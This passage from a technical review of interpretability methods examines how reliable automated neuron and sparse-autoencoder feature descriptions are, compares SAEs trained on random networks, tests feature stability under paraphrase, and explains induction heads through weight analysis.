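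A written description of a feature can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad and has low precision, because much of the text that fits it does not activate the feature. If the description were "'stop' after 'don't'", it would leave out "stop" after "won't", so it would be too narrow and have low recall.

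To measure precision, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description. Average precision was 0.64, so the neurons did not activate on about a third of the text that fit their descriptions. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the text that activated the neurons did not fit their descriptions. One neuron described as "days of the week" did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but did activate on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

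Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. If a neuron fires strongly on what its description covers and very weakly on much else, the description would get low recall even though it captures most of what the neuron does. This may explain part of the gap between the two tests, but not the low precision, which comes from neurons not firing at all on text their descriptions cover.

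In this group of high scorers, a description's OpenAI score was almost unrelated to its accuracy in the new test (r = −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its description is "years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction f of all excerpts do, the probability of this is

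1 − (1 − f)⁵ ≈ 5f

With "2001" in one excerpt in a thousand, the test would miss the error 99.5 percent of the time.

Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. More than 30 percent contain the phrase "related to", and a description such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in their descriptions. To test a neuron described as representing years, for example, they run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the model then answers 2001, the neuron carries the year in a form the model uses. For numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover 27 percent of the descriptions, they replaced the activations of growing shares of a layer's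 neurons, starting with the neurons that had the highest-scoring descriptions of the concept.

These neurons changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen ones did, except on numbers, where they changed them more often. Neurons chosen directly by activation, because they were high on the relevant words in the test inputs and low on other words, had much more effect throughout. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect. So activation correlation did find neurons that mattered, and the useful information was lost when GPT-4 turned a few top excerpts into a sentence. But 20 percent of a layer is more than a thousand neurons, and the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

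Bills and colleagues had a causal test of their own. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how far GPT-2's output probabilities moved, which can be called D(simulated). Then they fixed the neuron at its average activation and measured the movement again, D(average). The score is

1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

A neuron description can be tested by replacing the neuron's real activations with those predicted from the description. The score is 1 if the replacement doesn't change the model's output. Atkinson and Feucht report that this test required a lot of computation, so correlation was used for most neurons after it was found to be a reasonable proxy. That finding doesn't conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, because the score is a ratio, and a neuron with almost no influence on the output can still score close to 1.

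### Scores without a description

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list eleven studies that use simulation scores. They warn that a high score may come from the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description. A high score can also result from how researchers assemble the test.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for prediction rules that score well without any description. OpenAI's released files list the five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, a rule that used only this order scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160 using the descriptions. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, so 0.227 is somewhat optimistic.

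The rule works because the correlation pools tokens from all the excerpts. Chen splits the score into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w measures how well the predictions pick out the right tokens within an excerpt, and r_b measures how well they pick out the right excerpts. The quantity η is the correlation between the neuron's activations and their excerpt averages, and η̂ is the corresponding correlation for the predictions. Someone who knew every excerpt's average activation but nothing about its tokens would score exactly η, which averaged 0.288 for these neurons. A score of 0.16 is therefore weak evidence that a description identifies the right tokens.

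How excerpts are cropped can affect scores even more. Neuronpedia stores examples of sparse autoencoder features as 17-token windows centred on the highest activation. For 500 features from GPT-2 small, 91 percent of these windows peak on the ninth token. A rule that always predicts 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others scores 0.732.

Chen also found that descriptions do contain information. On windows cut at random positions, a commercial scoring model achieved an average correlation of 0.331 when it used the real descriptions of 49 features, but 0.013 after Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. He concluded that the level of a score means little unless it is higher than the score of the best rule that ignores the description. He did not find that published rankings of features were wrong.

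Rankings may have a separate problem, however, because van der Ben and colleagues found that redrawing the examples reshuffles the top features. In both of their models, stable differences between features accounted for almost none of the variation in simulation scores across draws. When they kept the examples and only reworded the descriptions, those differences accounted for 0.86 of the variation in Pythia-160M and 0.93 in Apertus-8B, so the simulator evidently does respond to a description's meaning. Choi and colleagues found more stable scores for neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Scores on two separate test sets were highly correlated and differed by 0.04 on average. Each test used the top 20 excerpts from its set and five random ones, so both concentrated on the same extreme of the neuron's behaviour.

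Human ratings are also inconclusive. Five researchers on Lee's team rated descriptions of neurons that had originally scored above 0.35. GPT-4's descriptions got 4.37 out of 5 with the original OpenAI prompt, but the average simulation score for neurons selected in the same way was only 0.23. The simulator was GPT-3.5, a weaker model, which probably lowered the score. The raters judged the descriptions against activations displayed on OpenAI's website, so a description that fitted those examples could get full marks even if it failed elsewhere.

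### Describing the output side

All the descriptions so far are about inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of describing a feature's effect on the output. In vocabulary projection, a simple form of weight tracing, they multiply the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and give GPT-4o mini the 50 tokens with the highest resulting logits and the 50 with the lowest. In token change, which is an intervention, they fix the feature at a high value while the model runs on 32 random prompts, then give GPT-4o mini the tokens whose logits changed most.

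The researchers then tested the descriptions against the feature's inputs and outputs. For inputs, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and a description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For outputs, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, which it would do by chance a third of the time.

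Combining the input and output descriptions gave the best results overall. On Gemma-2 2B, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percent on both tests. On the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, one input-side method did slightly better than the combinations on the input test, probably because its designers had selected descriptions by how well they predicted activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say their output test is fairly noisy. On that test, even the best methods matched the text in only 45 to 50 percent of cases for MLP features, compared with about 66 percent for residual-stream features.

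They also compared the input and output descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features whose descriptions passed both tests. The two were similar in 41 cases. In 23, they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and in another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

Output descriptions are also useful when there are no activating texts to read. Up to 29 percent of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders are "dead", meaning they never activate on the reference texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a sample of these features and built about 1,600 short prompts for each one from its output description and associated tokens. Of the sampled features, 62 percent in the residual stream and 9 percent in the MLP layers activated on at least one of their prompts. With so many prompts per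 feature, some of the activations may have had nothing to do with the description, but they show that many of these features can activate and that the reference texts just didn't include anything that activated them.

### Newer describers and polysemantic neurons

Average scores have risen a good deal since 2023. Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct for about $0.046 per neuron. A version of GPT-4o mini trained for the task wrote 25 descriptions for each neuron, separately for its positive and negative activations, and they kept the one with the highest simulation score. For one neuron in the last layer, a vague description about technical information scored 0.01, while a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Simulation scores can evidently separate good descriptions from useless ones, even if their absolute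 level is hard to interpret.

On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions beat those of a human expert who was allowed to revise them using the score.

| Subject model | Describer | Simulator | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.151 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Human expert | Llama-3.1 70B, prompted | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Automated | Llama-3.1 70B, prompted | 0.38 |
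| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Human expert | Llama-3.1 8B, trained for the task | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Automated | Llama-3.1 8B, trained for the task | 0.61 |

Much of the apparent progress from 0.15 to 0.61 comes from the simulator. Replacing the trained simulator with a prompted one lowers the score of the same descriptions to 0.38. Choi and colleagues note that training may teach a simulator connections between descriptions and activations that a person would not see. Better descriptions could explain the remaining rise from 0.15 to 0.38, but the subject model and the texts also changed. The test also used four top excerpts for every random one instead of equal numbers.

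A single description still fits a polysemantic neuron poorly, so Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use language models to write several. One model lists everything that seems to activate the neuron, another breaks the list into single conditions, and a clustering step groups conditions with similar meanings. Another model then rewrites each group's description up to five times, using the earlier scores as feedback. The researchers found about 5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1 8B, and 2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

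The rewriting raised scores by 0.05 to 0.10. The version without rewriting used the same groups of texts, so this gain doesn't measure the benefit of having several descriptions. Each description also has to cover only its own group, which is easier than predicting everything a neuron does.

*DUNE* (2026) splits the neuron itself into subunits. One example, from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, is a neuron that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The neuron's single description had an automated score of 0.93 before the split, so a high score did not mean that the neuron had only one meaning. The method divided it into 24 subunits, and the ones examined had more specific patterns.

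The newer results also complicate OpenAI's suggestion about later layers. In Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, Choi and colleagues found that average scores fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise again. With rewriting, Liu and colleagues found a similar dip in Llama and a different pattern in each of the other models.

| Gemma-2 2B | Qwen3 4B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 5: 0.663 | Layer 5: 0.589 | Layer 5: 0.508 |
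| Layer 9: 0.620 | Layer 9: 0.567 | Layer 10: 0.390 |
| Layer 18: 0.619 | Layer 18: 0.562 | Layer 20: 0.516 |
| Layer 25: 0.550 | Layer 25: 0.574 | Layer 31: 0.411 |

Only Gemma's scores fall steadily with depth. The largest model has the lowest score in every row, as expected from OpenAI's result, but the three models come from different companies and have different architectures and training data. Llama's neurons had about twice as many groups of meanings as the other models' neurons, which could be due to size or any of these other differences.

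## Sparse features and comparisons with random networks

One way to handle a polysemantic neuron is to write several descriptions of it. A more popular approach, motivated by the superposition hypothesis, is to describe the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons. In 2023, an article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compared recovering overlapping features to compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from few measurements. If only a few features are active at a time, one can often work out which combination produced a given activation vector.

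### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with one wide hidden layer. Researchers train it on the activations from one place in a model, usually the residual stream at a particular layer. Let x be one of these activation vectors. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here f is a function such as ReLU, and training pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions, with one direction d_j for each feature:

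x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j + b_dec

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as the average, over many activation vectors, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises activity in z, while λ sets the balance between them. Newer designs limit the activity directly. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU sets to zero every entry below a learned threshold. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Between 80 and 320 of these features were active at a time.

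The loss is not always lowest for the features a researcher wants. In the earlier example, where French, code and dates are three directions in a plane, a text with both French and code has the activation vector x = (½, √3/2). If the encoder takes dot products and applies ReLU, as in that example, z is (½, ½, 0). The decoder then reconstructs ½x, so the loss is ¼ + λ.

Suppose the SAE has a fourth feature, "French and code together", whose direction is x, and the encoder computes z_j = ReLU(2 d_j · x − 1). On this text, the fourth feature has an activation of 1 and the others have 0. The reconstruction is exact, so the loss falls to λ. When a text has only one of the three original features, that feature alone also gives an exact reconstruction. If French and code often occur together, training will favour the combined feature, whether or not the model uses the combination as a single feature.

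Researchers label SAE features the way they label neurons, from the texts that activate them most, so the labels can have all the same faults. With SAEs, researchers also have to ask whether the features come from the model or from the SAE and the text.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

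- every weight matrix redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step

The control was the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so its input carried no consistent information about words.

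Llama-3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 random features from each SAE. Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by "fuzzing", which takes less compute than simulating every activation. A language model reads a description and a set of excerpts with some tokens marked. It has to distinguish excerpts whose marked tokens activated the feature from those whose marked tokens did not, and the score is its AUROC.

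In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random models were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction quality. The pattern held when the researchers trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the dictionary size.

In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, one feature in layer 12 activates on the word "trainers". Its top examples are about tennis coaches, medical training devices and Asics shoes. A description that mentions the word "trainers" can predict this feature well, even though the network has learned nothing about coaches or shoes. Some descriptions were also wrong. Another feature, from a fully random version, activates on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the town of Starkville, but its description was about people or entities with authority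 over something.

Random layers can preserve the structure of their input. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are feature directions, z says which few features are active, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD, but the same few features are active, so an SAE might find them after the layer as it could before. Heap and colleagues tested small random MLPs, which are not linear, and found that their outputs were easy to reconstruct from few features even when the inputs were pure noise. Random networks may thus create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. The experiments do not establish which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

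The control fits this account. It kept all the trained weights but gave a word a different vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell sharply. High scores seem to depend more on consistent word vectors than on a trained network.

### A measure that separates trained from random

Heap and colleagues expected features of trained models to be more abstract, and looked for a simple way to measure this. They took the excerpts that activate a feature most and computed the share p_t of its total activation that falls on each token t in the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares is

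H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

A feature that activates only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. A feature that spreads its activation equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features remained tied to one or a few tokens. Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, since the control had the highest entropy of all and its features followed no describable pattern. The clearest difference appeared in plots of entropy against the fuzzing score. In random networks, features that covered many tokens had worse descriptions. Only the trained network had features that activated on many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

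In Pythia-70M, the random versions scored clearly lower than the trained model, but the gap narrowed in the larger models. This is one of the few direct results on how the reliability of these methods changes with model size. However, the larger models also had larger dictionaries, because each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream had dimensions. Heap and colleagues suggest that features in a larger dictionary are more specific and therefore easier to describe. The larger dictionaries could therefore have narrowed the gap without any change in the models' own representations.

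Two earlier comparisons were more favorable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite work on one-layer transformers in which description scores separated trained from random networks, and work on chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare as most words are. With chess data, a random network may therefore have less sparsity in its input to pass on.

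### Data with known features

Comparisons with random networks show that a good description is weak evidence of learned computation. They do not show how many of a trained model's features an SAE finds, because nobody has a complete list of those features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activation vectors from features they had chosen.

They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. For each true feature, they looked for the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two directions after scaling both to length one. They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

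1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average vector.

In the easier version of the test, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the other designs failed even though the data contained enough information to find the features.

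In the harder version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models.

| Design | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |

Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered were among the most common. With the frequencies used in this test, the most common 8 percent of features account for more than half of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct a great deal without finding the rest. A researcher who compared the four designs by explained variance would not have noticed that one found about five times as many features as the others.

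The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those of a real model. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true features. The bias towards common features could matter more than the overall recovery rate in studies of rare but dangerous behaviour.

### SAEs with random parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. The "frozen decoder" has random feature directions, and only the encoder learns. The "frozen encoder" has random directions that determine when features activate, while the thresholds and the decoder learn. In the "soft-frozen decoder", each feature direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

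They tested these versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. To score each description, they gave it to GPT-4o mini and had the model predict which of 100 excerpts activated the feature. Half of the excerpts did. The best random version averaged 0.87 on this test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. In sparse probing, they picked the single feature that best separated texts with a property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measured how accurately it predicted the property. In causal editing, they replaced some of the features for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

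The results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features, were as follows.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The random versions come close to the trained SAE on the last two tests, but a different one comes closest on each. An edit that does nothing would score 0.5 on causal editing, because the score averages the success of the intended change (0) with the preservation of other facts (1). In Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder reconstructed nothing (its explained variance was 0.000) and still scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained SAE scored only 0.527. The frozen decoder's 0.554 in the table is therefore only slightly better than making no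 change, and the soft-frozen decoder is the only random version that matches the trained SAE.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can be written as

d = 0.8 r + 0.6 v

where r is the random direction and v is a learned direction perpendicular to it. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is large. The encoder is free to learn as well, and it determines which texts activate a feature and hence what the description says. Good descriptions are not so surprising in these circumstances. With a frozen encoder, where the activation patterns really are random projections, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7.

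Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, which caps the learned component at about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691 and the causal editing score to 0.681, while the sparse probing score stayed at 0.637. Evidently, an SAE can do well on these tests even if its directions don't closely match the model's features. They argue that a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will, by chance, contain some that correlate with almost any concept.

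Training still helped. Across 30 comparisons for each test, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the random versions in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend training the random versions alongside any new design and reporting the difference on each test separately.

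### Features under paraphrase

A description would be of little use to a safety auditor if the active features changed whenever someone reworded a request. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether features stay active when sentences from Wikipedia are paraphrased. A minor paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, a medium one replaced all the content words before a target word, and a major one was a language model's rewrite of the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after paraphrasing, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. If s of the 20 features remain, the index is s / (40 − s).

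| Model, with parameters | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3, 1.0 billion | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2, 1.2 billion | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.8 billion | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2, 2.6 billion | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

These are averages over layers for SAEs. An index of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features remain, and 0.13 means about 5. Features are least stable in the smallest model and most stable in the largest, so this comparison gives no evidence that stability falls with size. However, the SAEs also differ in design and dictionary size, which makes the comparison a poor test of how size affects stability.

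The overlaps describe worst cases, not typical paraphrases. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the target word's activation vectors under the paraphrases and took the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. They then searched within these ranges for the vector that changed the top features most. This vector can combine extremes from different paraphrases, so there may be no sentence that produces it. They also chose target words with many dictionary senses, which makes the test harder.

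Their main example is a question about how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B at the word "culture" had biological descriptions. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" is one of the changes that defined the box. A targeted search inside the box found a vector at which all four features dropped out of the top eight. An auditor who relied on these features might miss the biological meaning. But the vector came from the search, so the example does not show that the new wording alone would have misled the auditor.

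The instability may come from a change in the model's own computation rather than from the SAE. Ladner and Althoff report that the model's next-token prediction changed for 21 percent of the minor paraphrases. In those cases, a faithful explanation should change too.

The researchers also retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep its reconstruction accurate throughout the box. This reduced the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90 percent, but made its reconstructions of the original sentences slightly worse. The top 20 features hardly became more stable, and only two or three of them were guaranteed to remain. The researchers attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself. Separating GPT-2's effect from the SAE's any further would require measuring how much the model's own neurons change under the same search.

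### Features of the activations and features of the model

The problem may go beyond how particular SAEs are trained or tested. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that any method that studies one layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations help to describe the statistical pattern in a layer's activation vectors, while features of the model are the ones that its later computations use.

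Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and all the data lie on a complicated curve. If the model treats x and y as unrelated, the curve is irrelevant to its computation. The activations will still lie on a curve, and an SAE may divide it into many segments, each with its own feature. The segments describe the data correctly, but the model doesn't use them. This also fits the results of Heap and colleagues, since random networks similarly preserve patterns in the text.

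Another example has four kinds of object: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model's features are red, blue, square and circle, and two of them are active for each object. An SAE can instead learn one feature for each combination. Only one feature is then active at a time, which is sparser, and the training loss favours this for the same reason it favoured "French and code together".

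Changing the sparsity penalty would not ensure that an SAE learns the features the model uses. If inputs contained three colours and three shapes at once, in every combination, each input would activate nine combined features but only six separate ones, so the SAE would tend to learn colours and shapes separately. The model might still use the combinations, because later layers need not rely on the sparsest description of the activations.

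In the essay's last example, a layer with ten ReLU neurons performs a step in a calculation: it can approximate x² with a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Later layers use only this sum, but the space of activations has nine other independent directions. Training an SAE on the activations alone gives it no information that would single out the direction for x². In a large MLP that performs many such calculations at once, the SAE's features could look meaningful without matching any of the results that later layers use.

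Several readers objected in the comments, and one proposed testing each feature by changing it and observing the output, which would expose features that have no effect. The Apollo researchers replied that this gives some evidence of whether a feature matters but does not distinguish the model's exact feature from a direction close to it. Changing one feature also affects the features that overlap with it. In the example with French, code and dates, adding the French direction to the activations raises the dot product with French by 1 but lowers the dot products with code and dates by ½ each.

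Another reader argued that "red square" and "red circle" are still useful features to a person, because they identify concepts the model represents and one can recover the effect of "red" by looking at what both do in later layers. The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence would apply to ordinary neurons, whose activations also contain all the information. If a researcher has to study the later layers to find out which combinations matter, the activations alone were not enough.

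This reply is convincing if the goal is to reconstruct the model's algorithm, but less so if the goal is only to know whether a text contains a red object. Other commenters thought the title was too strong, and the Apollo researchers agreed that they had no conclusive proof, which is why the title includes "may be". They suggest using information from several layers or from the weights, but doubt that existing methods of this kind, such as transcoders, solve all the problems in their examples.

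### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a statistical account of these failures. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Let q be a question, such as what a layer's activation will be on some text or how the output will change after an ablation. If D measures the difference between the network's true answer and the one the explanation predicts, the error of an explanation e is

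L(e) = average over q of D(true answer to q, answer from e)

A researcher has to decide which questions count, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors. The problem is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest error, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of the features. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, more data of the same kind will not help to choose between them.

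With colours and shapes, for example, the separate features and the combined features both reconstruct the activations perfectly. The sparsity penalty determines which set an SAE learns, and a researcher who sees only the result might mistake it for a discovery about the model. The paper's usual remedy for such ambiguity is to restrict the allowed explanations, for example by preferring simple ones. Sparsity is one such preference, and the Apollo essay shows how it could select the wrong features. The paper also warns that a preference for simplicity does not always leave only one explanation.

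If a score changes when a researcher redraws the examples, the estimate is too uncertain, and the researcher should report the variation. If even the best SAE reconstructs the activations poorly, sparse linear features may be the wrong kind of explanation. A fuzzing score measures only whether a description predicts activations, so it is a mistake to use it as evidence of learned computation. Researchers can detect this mistake by comparing the trained network with a random one, but they cannot use that comparison to choose between two sets of features that both fit the trained network.

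In response to the objection that a network implements one particular algorithm and researchers should look for it, the paper argues that they would still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Its requirements do not apply to exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses and includes many uses of SAEs. A feature with a suggestive label can be a good reason to run an experiment even if the label turns out to be wrong.

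### Evidence that the features are useful

In Golden Gate Claude, the best-known demonstration of SAEs, Anthropic amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began to mention the bridge and related subjects in all of its answers. The features' effect therefore matched their label. The more systematic output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues gives similar evidence for residual-stream features.

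Such results show that a direction can control the output, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use or that an SAE is the best way to find it. Potts (2026) discusses AxBench, a benchmark he helped create, in *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a satirical song about interpretability research. On AxBench, SAEs did worse at steering models than simple baselines. Potts also cites a later reply reporting that SAEs can beat those baselines, so the comparison appears to depend on how researchers select and use the features.

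SAEs are attractive mainly because they can find concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples from the start. But Potts notes that the number of features is fixed in advance, and that nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most important concepts in a model. A concept missing from the dictionary may still be present in the model. The only way to check with SAEs is to change the settings and train again, which is expensive. He estimates that the computation to train Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, would cost between $210,000 and $350,000.

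A feature that responds to harmful requests and passes tests on new texts can be useful for a safety monitor even if it is not one of the model's own units. Failing to find such a feature is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, particularly because the features that SAEs missed in the artificial tests were mostly rare.

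## Following weights from input to output

Weights, unlike activations, are the same for every text. In one simplified kind of transformer, a researcher who knows where the attention goes can multiply the weights together to calculate exactly how each input token affects each logit.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with attention blocks but no MLPs, and set layer normalisation aside. The simplest has no layers, only the direct path from embedding to logits. The product W_U W_E fully describes its behaviour, giving the effect of every token on the logit of every possible next token. At best, such a model learns how often one token follows another.

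An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. Up to a constant factor, its attention scores are

s_ij = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

and the softmax function turns the scores for position i into the shares a_ij. The QK product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, therefore determines where the head attends. The OV product, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what it copies from there. In a one-layer model, x_i and x_j are simply embeddings, so both products become tables over pairs of tokens. The table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the score with which one token attends to another, apart from the effect of their positions. The table W_U W_OV W_E gives the effect on every logit of attending to a token.

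If a researcher records the attention shares on a text and holds them fixed, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, with one term for the direct path and one for each head. Each term can be written as a table with an entry for every pair of input and output tokens, so a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives around 2.5 billion entries per table. Nobody can read them all, but Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries and found that most heads mainly make earlier tokens more likely to appear again.

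They measured this copying with the eigenvalues of the OV table, without reading its entries. An eigenvector is a weighted set of tokens that affects the logits of that same set, and a positive eigenvalue means the set makes itself more likely. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. The measure can be wrong about individual tokens. For example, the table with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 3, but its first token lowers its own logit.

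The tables also explain why a head makes certain mistakes. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". This happens because the QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither table can represent all three words together. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights, but did not measure how much these errors harm the model's predictions.

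### The induction head

With one head in each of two layers, and with fixed attention, the logits are

W_U (I + h₂)(I + h₁) W_E t = W_U W_E t + W_U h₁ W_E t + W_U h₂ W_E t + W_U h₂ h₁ W_E t

Here t stands for the input tokens, and I leaves the residual stream unchanged. The operations h₁ and h₂ move information between positions according to each head's attention shares and multiply it by the head's OV product. This step, called path expansion, turns a product of layers into a sum over paths. The first path skips both heads, the next two pass through one head each, and the last passes through both. The two heads on the last path act like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head copies from two tokens back.

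The first layer can also change where the second layer attends, which is how an induction head works. Suppose a text contains "purple kettle" and later "purple" again. In the first layer, one head always attends to the previous token, so it adds a copy of "purple" to the residual stream at "kettle". In the second layer, the induction head's query comes from the second "purple", and the key at "kettle" includes the copy of the first "purple". The query and key match, so the head attends to "kettle" and copies it to the output, which raises its logit.

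If e is the embedding of "purple", the part of the attention score responsible for the match is

eᵀ W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ e

where the raised numbers are layers. The product W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ is a virtual weight, since it connects the first head's output directly to the second head's attention. Elhage and colleagues call this link K-composition because the first head changes the second head's keys. Heads can also affect later queries (Q-composition) or the information that later heads copy (V-composition).

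If this account is right, the virtual weight should give a high score when the two tokens are the same, and the induction head's OV product should make the attended token more likely. Elhage and colleagues checked the eigenvalues of both tables and found them overwhelmingly positive for all the induction heads. They had selected these heads for their large virtual weights, which could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

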